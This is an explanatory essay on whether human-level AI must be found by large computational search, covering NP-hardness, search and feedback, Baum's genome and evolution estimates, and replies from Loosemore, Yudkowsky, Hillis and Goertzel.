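# Must human-level AI software be found by massive computational search?

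## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is software that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about how people could obtain it. People might be able to write it as they write a compiler or a payroll system, by working out what the parts must do and then coding them. Or the program might be too intricate for that, and only a huge computation that tries candidates and keeps the good ones could find it. Or people might write some of it and use computation to find the rest, in which case the argument is about the proportions.

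The pessimistic view of writing AI by hand borrows from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In a lecture, *What is Thought?*, the AI researcher Eric Baum (2004) described the mind as an evolved program that exploits the compact underlying structure of the world. In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, Baum (2008) called hand-coding such a program hopeless because finding one is probably NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. He called simulating evolution from scratch hopeless too, so he proposed a tool with which human designers and automatic search would build the code together. Opponents answer that designers need only supply the right starting conditions, and that intelligent organisation will then form without anyone specifying it in detail.

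### Running a program, finding it, and proving it the best

People mean different things when they call intelligence computationally hard. Some mean that an intelligent program would need absurd resources to run. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers the extreme case, a table that lists a reply to every possible conversation. If two people never say more than 10^20 bits to each other, which is a generous limit, the table is finite, so a program that converses like a person exists in principle. But the table would not fit in the observable universe. If nothing much more efficient were possible, no such program could be run in practice. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence that this is the case, and for anyone who thinks a computer can do what neurons do, the brain, with about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, strongly suggests that it isn't.

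A program that takes little computation to run can still take an enormous amount to find. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the point that an efficient program for passing as human might exist but take exponential resources to find, so that people could never write it. Baum and his critics are arguing about how hard such a program is to find.

Proving that a program is the best possible is a separate task from finding a good one, because it involves a claim about every rival program. A courier with fifty stops can drive a given route and can find a decent one in an afternoon, yet may never manage to show that no shorter route exists. The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* comes close to this problem when it treats AGI design as the task of finding the program with the highest score on some measure of intelligence. It conjectures that the work grows exponentially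 with the program's length. The essay concedes that nobody needs the best program of a given length, and a commenter argued further that builders want any solution, not the shortest. This concession weakens the conjecture considerably, because a proof that the best program is hard to find would not by itself show that good enough programs are hard to find.

### P, NP and NP-hard

Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 and the target 112, the answer is yes, because 23 + 31 + 58 = 112. Six numbers have only 64 subsets, so a person can find this answer by trying them all. Each additional number doubles the number of subsets. Sixty numbers have about 10^18 subsets, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second could need more than thirty years. Checking a proposed answer remains easy,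 because it only requires adding up the chosen numbers.

Complexity theorists study how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the input, n. They count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every input. A problem outside P is intractable. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Subset sum is in NP, and so is factoring, the example in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Anyone can check two large prime factors by multiplying them, while online encryption depends on the difficulty of recovering the primes from their product.

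A reduction is a quick translation of one problem into another. Suppose a fast program splits a collection of numbers into two halves with equal totals whenever such a split exists. That program can also solve subset sum. The six numbers above total 239. Adding a seventh, 15, which is 239 − 2 × 112, brings the total to 254. Each half must then total 127, so the original numbers in the half with the 15 must total 112. The program returns 15 + 23 + 31 + 58 and 14 + 47 + 66, which shows that 23, 31 and 58 total 112. Equal splitting is therefore at least as hard as subset sum.

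A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Subset sum and equal splitting are NP-complete, as are Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles when they can grow to any size. On their blog, the complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch add the question of whether the player about to move in the board game Settlers of Catan can win at once (*Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel*, 2026).

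A fast algorithm for any one NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Most researchers think this is too good to be true, and so believe that P and NP differ. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, consider this a better reason than the other usual one, that many people have looked for such an algorithm and failed. Neither reason is a proof, and whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026.

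### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, in which a method must solve every input, including the hardest of each size. Many individual inputs may be easy. In subset sum, for example, if none of sixty numbers exceeds 1,000, no total can exceed 60,000, and a computer can go through the numbers one at a time while keeping a list of the totals it can reach so far. This takes at most a few million steps instead of 10^18. Subset sum is hard only if the numbers have many digits.

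A problem's average-case difficulty is its difficulty on typical inputs, and which inputs are typical depends on the probability distribution chosen. The same NP-hard problem can be easy on average under one distribution and hard under another. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, and P ≠ NP alone would not guarantee that such problems exist. For the problem of designing a mind, it is not obvious what set of inputs the distribution would cover.

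An approximate answer may also be good enough. For subset sum, a fast algorithm can always get within one per cent of the best total that does not exceed the target. Some other problems are harder to approximate. One is to choose as few points as possible in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. Fortnow and Gasarch report that, even when each point has at most three links, no fast algorithm can guarantee a choice closer than a factor of 145/144 to the smallest, an excess of about 0.7 per cent, unless P = NP. That excess would probably not matter to an engineer, but the result shows that whether an approximation is good enough has to be argued problem by problem.

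Complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows as inputs get larger without limit, but real inputs are limited in size. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps, which is exponential, would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10,000 steps, which is polynomial. NP-hard also does not mean "needs exponential time". Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI has found a method for the NP-complete logic problem 3-SAT that takes less than exponential time. Yet according to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that method tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory. A human-level AI is a single thing to build, so it is unclear what endless series of ever larger versions a growth rate could apply to.

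The list *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes from considerations like these that complexity theory sets no practical bound on AI. That goes a little too far, since some hardness results cover approximate answers and average cases, and a proof of NP-hardness is a good reason to stop looking for one fast method that handles every case. But as a description of practice, the claim has support from within the field. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, remark that examples of real-world problems that still need P = NP are running out, and ask what P = NP would now add apart from breaking codes.

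### Search, and what a failed attempt is worth

Search means finding a program, or a set of numbers, by generating candidates and testing them. Evolution is a search, and so is training a neural network, which follows a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network's numbers most improve its results. The computation a search needs depends partly on the number of candidates, but far more on how much information each failure provides.

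Suppose a player has to find a hidden string of 40 bits, each 0 or 1. There are 2^40 such strings, about 1.1 trillion. In a blind search, the only reply to a guess is "right" or "wrong", so a wrong guess rules out one string and gives no other clue. At a million guesses a second, the search takes up to 13 days for 40 bits and up to 38 billion years for 80.

Now let the reply be the number of correct bits. The player starts with any string, say forty zeros, and flips the first bit. If the count goes up, the player keeps the change; if it goes down, the player flips the bit back and moves on to the next. One pass along the string settles everything in about 40 guesses. This is local search, which improves a current candidate by small changes and keeps what helps. For 80 bits it needs about 80 guesses. Between the two games lie others, in which the reply covers blocks of bits and the player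 works through one block at a time:

| Reply to each guess | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole string is right | about 1.1 trillion |
| How many of the two 20-bit halves are right | about 2.1 million |
| How many of the four 10-bit blocks are right | about 4,100 |
| How many of the eight 5-bit blocks are right | about 250 |
| How many of the 40 bits are right | about 40 |

The number of possible strings is the same in every row. Forty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one string out of 2^40, provided each answer halves the remaining candidates. In the blind game, the answer is nearly always "wrong" and rules out almost nothing. The astronomical number of possible programs is therefore not enough to show that a program must be out of reach, because the difficulty also depends on how many candidates each answer rules out.

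Aaronson uses the same contrast to rebut the creationist comparison of evolution to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. The expected time for a tornado to assemble the plane by chance grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* similarly argues that, in general problem-solving, trying everything is the best method only when bad solutions carry no information about good ones, and that real problems are rarely like that.

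Feedback has to guide the search toward a solution. In the subset-sum example, 14 + 31 + 66 makes 111, one short of the target of 112, but only the 31 belongs to the solution. No single addition, removal or swap gets closer to 112, so a local search that accepts only improvements would stop there. Hard cases of NP-hard problems are full of such dead ends, which is why measuring how close an attempt is to the target can help so little.

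### Compact programs and prior assumptions

Baum's argument that the program of the mind is NP-hard to find is about compact programs, which are much shorter than the data or behaviour they account for. He also calls them Occam programs, after Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations. Learning theory explains why a compact program that fits the data is likely to work on new cases. If a program errs on more than one per cent of cases, its chance of getting m randomly drawn examples all right is below 0.99^m. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so the chance that any program of that length is this inaccurate and still gets every example right is below 2^k × 0.99^m. For k = 1,000 and m = 70,000, that chance is well under one in a thousand, so a program this short that fits all the examples will almost certainly do well on new cases. A program long enough to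 store all 70,000 answers could fit any set of answers, so its success on them is no evidence that it will get the next one right.

Finding a short program that fits the data looks like an NP problem, because a candidate program is easy to check, if it runs quickly, but apparently hard to find. Fortnow wrote in 2009 that if P equalled NP, learning would become easy, because one could just find the smallest program consistent with the data. The newsgroup poster cplxphil (2009) quotes this passage in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem* and wonders whether tasks such as vision and language really belong to NP. The question is fair, because someone would first have to define a correct solution and a quick way to check it.

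A preference for short programs is an inductive bias, meaning something a learner assumes before seeing data that makes some solutions easier to find than others. In the guessing game, a player who knows beforehand that the hidden string reads the same in both directions has only 20 bits to find, so blind search takes about a million guesses instead of a trillion. This knowledge shortens the search as much as a computer a million times faster would, but a count of the guesses doesn't include it.

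A figure for the computation behind intelligent software is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and three questions help in any particular case. The first is what the search had to find, which could be a whole program, the numbers inside a program that people had already written, or a better version of some part. The second is what people supplied in advance, including the test used to tell good candidates from bad ones. The third is how much computation the remaining work took, counted where possible in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer).

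## Baum's argument that the program of the mind is NP-hard to find

Eric Baum took a doctorate in physics and later worked on machine learning at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. *What Is Thought?*, the 2004 book behind his lecture of that name, deals with language, consciousness and free will as well as AI. Its case against writing a mind by hand has four premises:

1. The mind is, in Baum's words, "a complex but still compact program", and the DNA contains it.
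2. The program copes with new situations because it is compact.
3. Finding compact programs is NP-hard in every case that theorists have studied, if the case is rich enough to be interesting.
4. Evolution found this program by trying a vast number of creatures.

If Baum's argument is right, a programmer who sets out to write a mind is trying to solve a huge NP-hard problem with far less computation than evolution used.

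When the AI researcher Richard Loosemore challenged the argument in 2006, Baum replied that he was "not claiming to have proved that building a human is NP-hard". He also described the claim that evolution found a very compact program as a hypothesis. The link between compactness and coping with new situations starts from a theorem about learning single concepts from examples. Baum extended it to a conjecture about meaning in general, and *Project to Build Programs that Understand* lists a version of that conjecture as Hypothesis 1. The claim about NP-hardness is also an extrapolation, from problems that theorists had analysed to one they had not. Baum admitted that this was not exactly rigorous, but said he would bet on it.

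### A compact program in the genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, reports Baum's estimate that the useful content is only about 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, more than a million for each of those bits, so the genome cannot list the brain's connections one by one. It has to contain rules for growing a brain that then learns. Baum compares the genome to source code and the brain to the executable program compiled from it.

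*Project to Build Programs that Understand* uses the growth of a limb to show how so short a description can work. A human engineer would probably write an enormous specification, with separate entries for the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels. In a growing body, the bones follow a short set of rules. Muscle cells attach to whatever bone is there and grow with use, nerves grow until they reach muscles, and blood vessels grow toward cells that are short of oxygen. A mutation that changes a bone needs no matching mutations elsewhere, because everything else adjusts to the new bone. Mutations therefore produce a working body fairly often. For example, one can give a fly an extra pair of wings in place of its halteres, the small balancing organs behind the wings. Baum concludes that compact code is easier to improve by trial and error and also handles new cases better.

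The weakest part of Baum's argument is the step from compactness to understanding. In a 2004 review of the book, Aarre Laakso pointed out that the file-compression program WinZip makes data much smaller, yet nobody thinks it grasps what the data means. Baum could reply that WinZip doesn't compress enough kinds of data by enough. Laakso saw no reason to think that a better WinZip would understand anything either, and found no answer in the book. Learning theory supplies part of an answer, because its guarantee covers short programs that answer questions correctly, and a zip file doesn't answer questions. But the guarantee extends only to new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones. People often cope with cases from other sources, and Baum has to rely on his conjecture to explain how.

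### What evolution could afford to try

The most direct way to find a compact program is blind search, which tests all programs in order of length and needs about 2^n trials to cover those of n bits. Baum estimated very roughly that evolution went through 10^35 creatures before producing humans. Since 2^116 is about 8 × 10^34, that many trials would cover the programs of 116 bits, about the length of fourteen letters of stored text. Baum put the limit of such a search at about 100 bits "but not much longer".

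As Palermo quotes it, this passage gives 10^33 as the number of programs to search when n is 100. The formula in the same passage, 2^(n−1), gives 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, so the quoted figure is about 1,600 times too large. The error does not affect the argument, because both numbers are below 10^35 and blind search for a program of 80 million bits is infeasible either way, since 2^80,000,000 has 24 million digits.

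Baum then imagined a search method that could find the best program of n bits by examining no more than n^4 candidates. For n = 80 million this comes to 4 × 10^31, which he rounded to 10^32, and evolution could have examined that many.

The number of creatures that have ever lived is very uncertain. In *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, Smith (2006) notes that another page of Baum's book gives a range of 10^30 to 10^40, which he considers inferior to his own estimate. Smith estimated that about 7 × 10^31 photosynthetic plankton, which he took to be most of the cells in the sea, are alive at any one time. Assuming that they divided every one to ten days for 2.2 to 3.5 billion years, he calculated a total of between 2.8 × 10^42 and 3.6 × 10^44 organisms. Baum took the figure of 10^44 from Smith for *Project to Build Programs that Understand*. That figure is probably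 too high, because Smith assumed around a billion plankton cells per cubic centimetre of water, whereas seawater usually holds about a million bacteria of all kinds per cubic centimetre.

How much this matters depends on the kind of search. The table shows the longest program that three kinds of search could find with a given number of trials. In the last column, the number of trials needed grows exponentially but very slowly, by one part in a million for each bit added to the program.

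| Number of trials | Blind search, 2^n | Search needing n^4 trials | Search needing 1.000001^n trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 100 bits | 32 million bits | 69 million bits |
| 10^35 | 116 bits | 560 million bits | 81 million bits |
| 10^40 | 133 bits | 10 billion bits | 92 million bits |
| 10^44 | 146 bits | 100 billion bits | 101 million bits |

Going from the lowest count of creatures to the highest multiplies the trials by a hundred trillion but adds only 46 bits to what blind search can reach, while changing the search method adds tens of millions of bits or more. The last column shows that a program of 80 million bits can be within reach even when the number of trials needed grows exponentially, if the exponent is small enough.

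No known algorithm does what Baum imagined. If an algorithm always found the best program for any data within n^4 trials, and the programs ran quickly, it would solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time and so prove that P equals NP. Evolution presumably did something easier. Palermo suggests that a search of only about n^4 trials becomes believable if it can stop at a good program instead of the best one, and can get there by hill climbing (local search). Baum agreed that evolution did not need the best program. He explained that hill climbing is powerful because it changes one component of a working solution and leaves the rest alone, which tests whether that component helps in its actual surroundings.

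Baum also thought that evolution had become better at searching over time. He pointed to genes that work as meaningful units, such as the *ey* gene, which is in effect an instruction to "build an eye here". Once such units existed, mutations could rearrange whole eyes and limbs instead of single letters of DNA, and a much larger share of the changes were useful. Evolution had run for billions of years before these units appeared. On this view, the genome contains both the results of a search and the tools that made later searching more efficient, and a programmer starting from nothing would have neither.

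The comparison between evolution and a search for a program has limits. Palermo asks which organism counts as the fittest, given that ants vastly outnumber people. He also doubts that genes, which have to build a body that reproduces, are much like a program that has to print a fixed string of data. Baum's figures are best read as a rough estimate of how much searching evolution could do. They show that evolution cannot have found the genome by blind search, but not how hard the problem was for the method it did use.

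### Is finding a compact program NP-hard?

Many of the hardness results theorists have proved about learning concern a narrower task than the one Baum needs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey of the standard mathematical account of learning from examples, explains that the earliest of these results, by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant, apply to learners that must give their answer in a particular form. The difficulty can disappear if the learner is allowed to use a different form.

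Suppose a bank lends to anyone who is employed and owns a home, or has savings, or is young and has a guarantor. A learner sees past applications with the bank's decisions, and has to work out a rule that predicts new ones. If its answer must also consist of three alternatives joined by "or", the general problem is NP-hard. But the bank's rule is equivalent to four requirements that every borrower meets:

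- employed, or has savings, or young
- employed, or has savings, or has a guarantor
- owns a home, or has savings, or young
- owns a home, or has savings, or has a guarantor

A learner that may answer in this second form can list every possible requirement that mentions up to three features, then cross out each one that some successful applicant failed to meet. With 20 yes-or-no features there are fewer than 64,000 requirements, which a computer can check in a moment. The bank would approve anyone who meets all the remaining requirements, and after enough examples, hardly anyone the bank would approve fails to meet them. The list is longer than the bank's own rule and needs more examples, but it is still short enough to generalise. The learner can therefore find a usable rule easily even though the shortest rule is hard to find.

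Some hardness results hold whatever form the answer takes, but they rest on cryptographic assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. For programs in general, the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding a short, fast program to fit given data is NP-hard, if the reductions may use random choices. This theorem would have helped Baum's argument most, but it was published eighteen years after his book, in *NP-hardness of learning programs and partial MCSP* (2022), which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) cites.

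Baum considered the reuse of code essential to compactness. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how to choose a single helper, a reusable piece of code, that shortens a collection of programs as much as possible. It simplifies the programs to rows of symbols, and a helper can only fix the symbols in certain positions. In the rows ABX, ABY and AXY, a helper that fixes the A at the start fits all three rows and saves three symbols, while one that fixes both A and B fits only two rows but saves four. Fixing more positions saves more symbols in each row but fits fewer rows, and finding the best compromise in a large collection is NP-complete. Real programs have more structure, which makes choosing a helper even harder.

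Baum's extrapolation has therefore held up well for finding the best answer in the worst case. It is much less secure for building a mind, which has to deal with one particular world and needs only a good enough program. On Baum's own theory, that world has an unusually compact structure, so it may be far from the worst case. Baum answered that a good enough program is typically NP-hard to find too. This is true of some problems, including the earlier one about choosing points in a network, but false in the bank's case. Nobody has worked out which of these two problems building a mind resembles.

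### People name the concepts and machines write the modules

In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, Baum calls direct simulation of evolution hopeless, because nobody will be able to run through 10^44 creatures, each of which would also need a simulated world. He adds that automatic methods which take in new knowledge too easily will memorise their examples instead of generalising. Readers often take Baum to be more encouraging about computation than this, and to be saying that only massive computation can produce AI. Palermo, for example, expected after reading the book that general intelligence would probably require a massive computational search.

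In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter raised a related possibility, that evolution had packed into the genes something comparable to the number Ω. The first n binary digits of Ω contain the answers to 2^n questions that no general procedure can settle. If the genes held something like this, even a cleverly designed short algorithm could progress too slowly to catch up. Designers could copy the information from the genes or the brain, but the important part would remain unexplained. Hutter gave no evidence that the genes contain such information.

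Baum also gives reasons to doubt that people could write the program by hand, and these would mostly hold even if his claim about NP-hardness were wrong. He cites the experience of Terry Winograd, whose early program SHRDLU followed English instructions about a simulated world of blocks and looked very promising, but who later co-wrote a book on why nobody could craft a program that understands. Baum thinks the mind contains many ingenious modules, and that working out any one of them would take at least a doctoral dissertation. People can't find the code by introspection, because they use their mental modules much as they use Microsoft Word, knowing what it is for and when to open it but not how it works.

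Baum's proposal comes from the comparison with Word. His Hypothesis 2 is that people do have access to their thoughts at the level of meaning, where they call modules by name. He uses "concept" for the name and "module" for the code that does the work. People are good at naming concepts and giving examples of them, and bad at writing the modules, so he would divide the labour along that line. The means is a CAD (computer-aided design) tool, which works as follows:

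1. The designer names a concept and supplies examples of it, a test of success, and a set of instructions from which to build the module.
2. An automatic search looks for a module that passes the test.
3. If it finds one, the tool turns the module into a new instruction, which the designer can use in handwritten code and which later searches can use as a building block.
4. If it fails, the designer thinks of simpler concepts that might help, has the tool build those first, and then tries again.

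A small calculation shows why this could help so much. Suppose a program consists of 30 steps, each chosen from 30 instructions. There are 30^30 such programs, about 2 × 10^44, which matches the highest estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived. Suppose a designer can split the program into six parts of five steps and test each part separately. Each part has 30^5 possibilities, about 24 million, so all six take at most 146 million trials. The separate tests reduce the number of trials, as the replies about blocks of bits did in the guessing game.

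The tool would also aid the search by giving the modules a simulation of their domain to act on, such as a simple model of space and physics. They could then deal with an unfamiliar object by working out what would happen to it. Designers would also supply what Baum calls scaffolds, which are procedures with slots left open. His example is a chess program in which a few lines of code look ahead through possible moves and another routine scores the resulting positions. With different moves and a different scoring routine, the same few lines can play Othello.

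For the search itself, Baum preferred a system called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe it as an economy of small programs that start as random code. The programs bid for the right to act, and an auctioneer picks the highest bid using no information about the problem. The winner pays its bid to the program that acted before it, so a program earns money by leaving the problem in a state from which others can profit. Programs that lose money die out. Hayek learned to solve puzzles that required stacking as many as 200 blocks in a given order. Although the programs started out random, Smith remarks that the system had considerable built-in knowledge about the format of the problem, and tools designed to suit it.

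Baum's approach leaves much of the work to people, who would choose the concepts, examples, tests, simulation and scaffolds. The computer would search for modules small enough for it to find. Baum didn't estimate how much computation this would take, and when he wrote, he had tried the approach only on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

### Loosemore's objection: NP-hard in terms of what?

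Loosemore's main complaint was that Baum had assumed what he needed to show. Calling a problem NP-hard is meaningful only after someone has stated it mathematically, with a definite input and a definite test for a correct answer, and nobody had done this for the design of a mind. The nearest formal work he knew of was on learning grammars, and he thought its assumptions about grammar were outrageously implausible. He also rejected learning theory's definition of generalisation. He argued that theorists had chosen it because they could prove things about it, and that human generalisation is probably a cluster of more complicated processes.

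Baum replied that he was extending the intuition behind rigorous results. He conceded that P might equal NP, and that an NP-hard problem can be easy on average or in a particular case. But he regarded such hopes as wishful thinking, and remarked that anyone who relies on cryptography already makes much stronger assumptions. This is a reasonable defence of a hunch, but it does not supply the missing definition, and without one nobody can check whether designing a mind is one of the problems that learning theorists have shown to be hard.

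Loosemore also argued that NP-hardness describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, not how much work it takes to build one thing of one size. He made up a formula in which evolution needs 2.5 × (N/7 + 1)^6 planet-years to produce a language mechanism with N basic concepts, where a planet-year is a year's work by all the human DNA on a planet. He gave the results as 64 planet-years for 7 concepts and about 7 billion for 300, but these figures leave out the 2.5 in his formula. With it, they are 160 and about 18 billion. He argued that if the human mechanism needs only seven concepts, it doesn't matter whether the problem is NP-hard.

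The example doesn't fit the argument. Loosemore said that his formula made the problem NP-hard in a sense, but a sixth power is a polynomial, and theorists class problems that can be solved in polynomial time as easy. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, questioned Loosemore's use of the term and quoted the standard definitions. Loosemore answered that he had been following Baum's loose usage.

His point holds with a better example. If N concepts take 2^N seconds, which really is exponential, then seven take about two minutes, thirty take 34 years, and 300 take about 2 × 10^90 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Whether the job is trivial or impossible depends on N, and also on how fast the exponential grows, as the column for 1.000001^n in the table above shows. To show that an NP-hard problem is out of reach, Baum would need the size of the problem and the growth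 rate of the best available method. He had an estimate of the size, 80 million bits, but none of the growth rate.

### Yudkowsky's objection: evolution made steady progress

In July 2006, Baum put a version of his argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He wrote that crafting the software of intelligence is NP-hard, so human thought improved greatly once language let millions or billions of brains pass on and accumulate small advances. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, replied that NP-hard problems do not allow small advances to accumulate, because changing one part of a solution breaks something else.

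He agreed that the best possible intelligence is NP-hard to find, and probably beyond any computer. But if every usable solution were that hard to find, all organisms before the first humans would have had no intelligence, and evolution would have found the human mind by sheer luck, because a search of 10^44 creatures would have been far too small. If even improvements were NP-hard to find, he added, each equal step in intelligence would have taken exponentially more generations than the one before, and the history of the human family shows nothing like that pattern.

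Yudkowsky's description is wrong as a general statement about NP-hard problems. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns is NP-hard. If four towns lie at the corners of a square with one-kilometre sides, a route that follows two opposite sides and both diagonals crosses itself and is 4.83 kilometres long. Replacing the diagonals with the other two sides removes the crossing and shortens the route to 4 kilometres. In a tour of a thousand towns, the same kind of change leaves the rest of the tour intact, so the savings add up until no such change helps. Smith notes that in practice, local search finds near-optimal tours very quickly. Other NP-hard problems do behave as Yudkowsky described. Subset sum, for example, has near misses that no small change can improve.

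So a problem can be NP-hard even if progress on it is steady, though such progress does show that the search was not blind and that better solutions often lay close to existing ones. Yudkowsky's argument about generations is harder to assess because nobody has a scale for judging whether two steps in intelligence are equal.

*Computation complexity of AGI design* takes up Baum's remark about luck. It accepts that evolution was extremely unlikely to produce human intelligence, and explains the success by observer selection. It argues that in an infinite universe even the least likely event happens somewhere, and only the places where intelligence evolved contain anyone to wonder about it. The essay applies this argument to one hard component of the mind and says ordinary natural selection could improve the rest. Its author later called this treatment of probability unforgivably oversimplified.

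Baum also believed that evolution searched efficiently, so he did not need luck of that kind. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether programmers could do the same. If small changes to a working mind often improve it, programmers who can get a first version working should be able to improve it step by step. Baum doubted this because he thought small changes help only when the code is already compact and built from meaningful parts, and evolution took billions of years to produce code like that. He intended his CAD tool as a shortcut, with people supplying the meaningful parts from their own understanding.

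Yudkowsky accepted one qualification, which he credited to Justin Corwin. Evolution may have been working near the bottom of the range of possible designs, where early solutions were so inefficient that big improvements were easy to find. The search could still become NP-hard among better designs. Yudkowsky thought this would make little practical difference, because an AI that reached the hard part of the search would already be far beyond evolved intelligence. Whether he was right depends on how much easy improvement remains above the human level, which neither he nor Baum could measure.

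## The reply that designers can set conditions from which intelligence emerges

Baum's example of the growing limb also supports a more hopeful conclusion than the one he drew. If muscles, nerves and blood vessels find their places by following a few rules of growth, a designer who knew those rules could grow a limb without specifying where each part goes. A mind might form in a similar way. Its designers would set the boundary conditions, which are the architecture, learning rules, goals and environment, and the detailed organisation would develop from these. This is usually called emergence, the formation of organised behaviour from simpler parts and rules without anyone specifying it in detail.

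Hillis (1988) notes in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* that the forces between water molecules are local and fairly simple, yet they produce six-sided snowflakes, whirlpools and boiling. Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer, compares the builder of a thinking machine to a brewmaster. Yeast does most of the chemistry in beer, so the brewmaster needs to know which ingredients, temperature and container suit the yeast, but not how the chemistry works.

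The comparison works well because many different outcomes would be acceptable. It doesn't matter which snowflake forms, and no two barrels of beer have their molecules in the same places. If minds are like this, a vast number of detailed arrangements would count as intelligent, and the right conditions would lead to one of them without anyone having to select it. Baum's estimate of 80 million bits would then overstate the designer's task, because many of those bits could have been different.

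Baum and Ben Goertzel, the researcher who has done most to build a system on this view, both spoke at a workshop on AGI in Washington in May 2006. Goertzel (2007) recalls organising it with his colleague Bruce Klein to bring academic researchers and futurists together. In *Panel Discussion* (Franklin, de Garis and colleagues, 2006), eight speakers, including Baum and Goertzel, discussed what was holding the field back. A blogger who summarised the video in *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?* listed building an emergent system, as opposed to one that engineers can test in stages, as one of the obstacles, but did not record who raised it. Goertzel and Hillis set out the view in more detail in their own writings.

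### Two simulations and a substrate for thought

Hillis gives two examples of producing organised behaviour on a computer without fully understanding that behaviour. The first is a model of flowing water. Physicists have long known the equations of flow but can solve them only in a few simple cases. The model replaces the water with particles of equal mass that all move at the same speed along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules don't move this way, but the model's collisions conserve energy and the number of particles, which is enough to produce smooth flow, trails of vortices and turbulence that Hillis calls indistinguishable from the real thing.

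In the second example, Hillis evolved programs that sort numbers. Each program was a pattern of comparisons and exchanges, and its chance of surviving to produce offspring depended on how accurately and efficiently it sorted. Very efficient programs evolved after tens of thousands of generations in a population of hundreds of thousands, which amounts to billions of candidates. Hillis did not understand in detail how these programs worked, and admitted that if the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

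The physicists who built the fluid model needed hardly any computer search because, as Hillis points out, they knew a lot about fluids and could tell which features mattered. The sorting programs came from a large search that Hillis set up. "Emergence" covers both cases, so we can't infer from the word alone how much computation a designer will need.

Hillis hoped to build an artificial substrate that people could then "inoculate" with human knowledge, much as they teach a child. He called the idea that a big random network would start thinking seductive but unproductive, and noted that earlier attempts at emergent intelligence had been disappointing. To estimate how much knowledge the substrate would need, he started from experiments in which people memorise random syllables at less than 100 bits a second. At 100 bits a second, twenty years of sixteen-hour days come to about 42 billion bits.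 He knew of no evidence that people can sustain more than a few bits a second, and settled on a total of a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. That is about twelve times Baum's figure for the genome, but nobody would have to search for any of it, since teachers could supply it.

Yudkowsky, in his 2006 reply to Baum, argued that teaching is the easy part. Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers taught to use symbols, picked up some human ways of thinking, but not enough to attend college. A person who hears "try to falsify your theories" may learn something important, but a rock with those words carved on it learns nothing. Yudkowsky compared such instructions to levers on an enormously complex machine that people didn't build. A child raised in total darkness grows up blind, but that doesn't mean the software for seeing is stored in light. Genes determine what the brain takes from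 its surroundings. If he is right, we can infer little from the billion bits of culture about how hard it is to build something that can learn them.

### Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel has spent decades trying to build such a learner. In *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel (2006) treats the mind as a web of patterns and says he aims to get a "baby Novamente" to evolve the right mental structures by interacting with a simulated world. He and his colleagues had been writing Novamente, a large program, since 2001. Its predecessor, Webmind, was meant to run as many independent agents spread across the internet, which late-1990s technology could not support.

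The designers of Novamente hand-coded its memory, the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as nodes and links. A link can join several nodes or point at other links. The designers also wrote rules for reasoning with uncertain information, a method for evolving small programs, a way of dividing attention among the contents of memory, and a simulated body and world in which a human teacher could reward the system. Novamente had to learn or evolve its concepts, the strengths of its links, and its procedures for acting.

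Goertzel (2007) explains how one such concept could form. If the nodes for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" keep becoming active together, a process called map encapsulation detects this and creates a new node for the whole group, which the system can then reason about as a single thing. Goertzel expected the same process to work on the system's own behaviour. The system would detect patterns in what it did, store them as a model of itself, and so behave in new ways that produced further patterns. He thought that if he could get this feedback to work, it would produce reflective awareness without anyone writing a module called "self".

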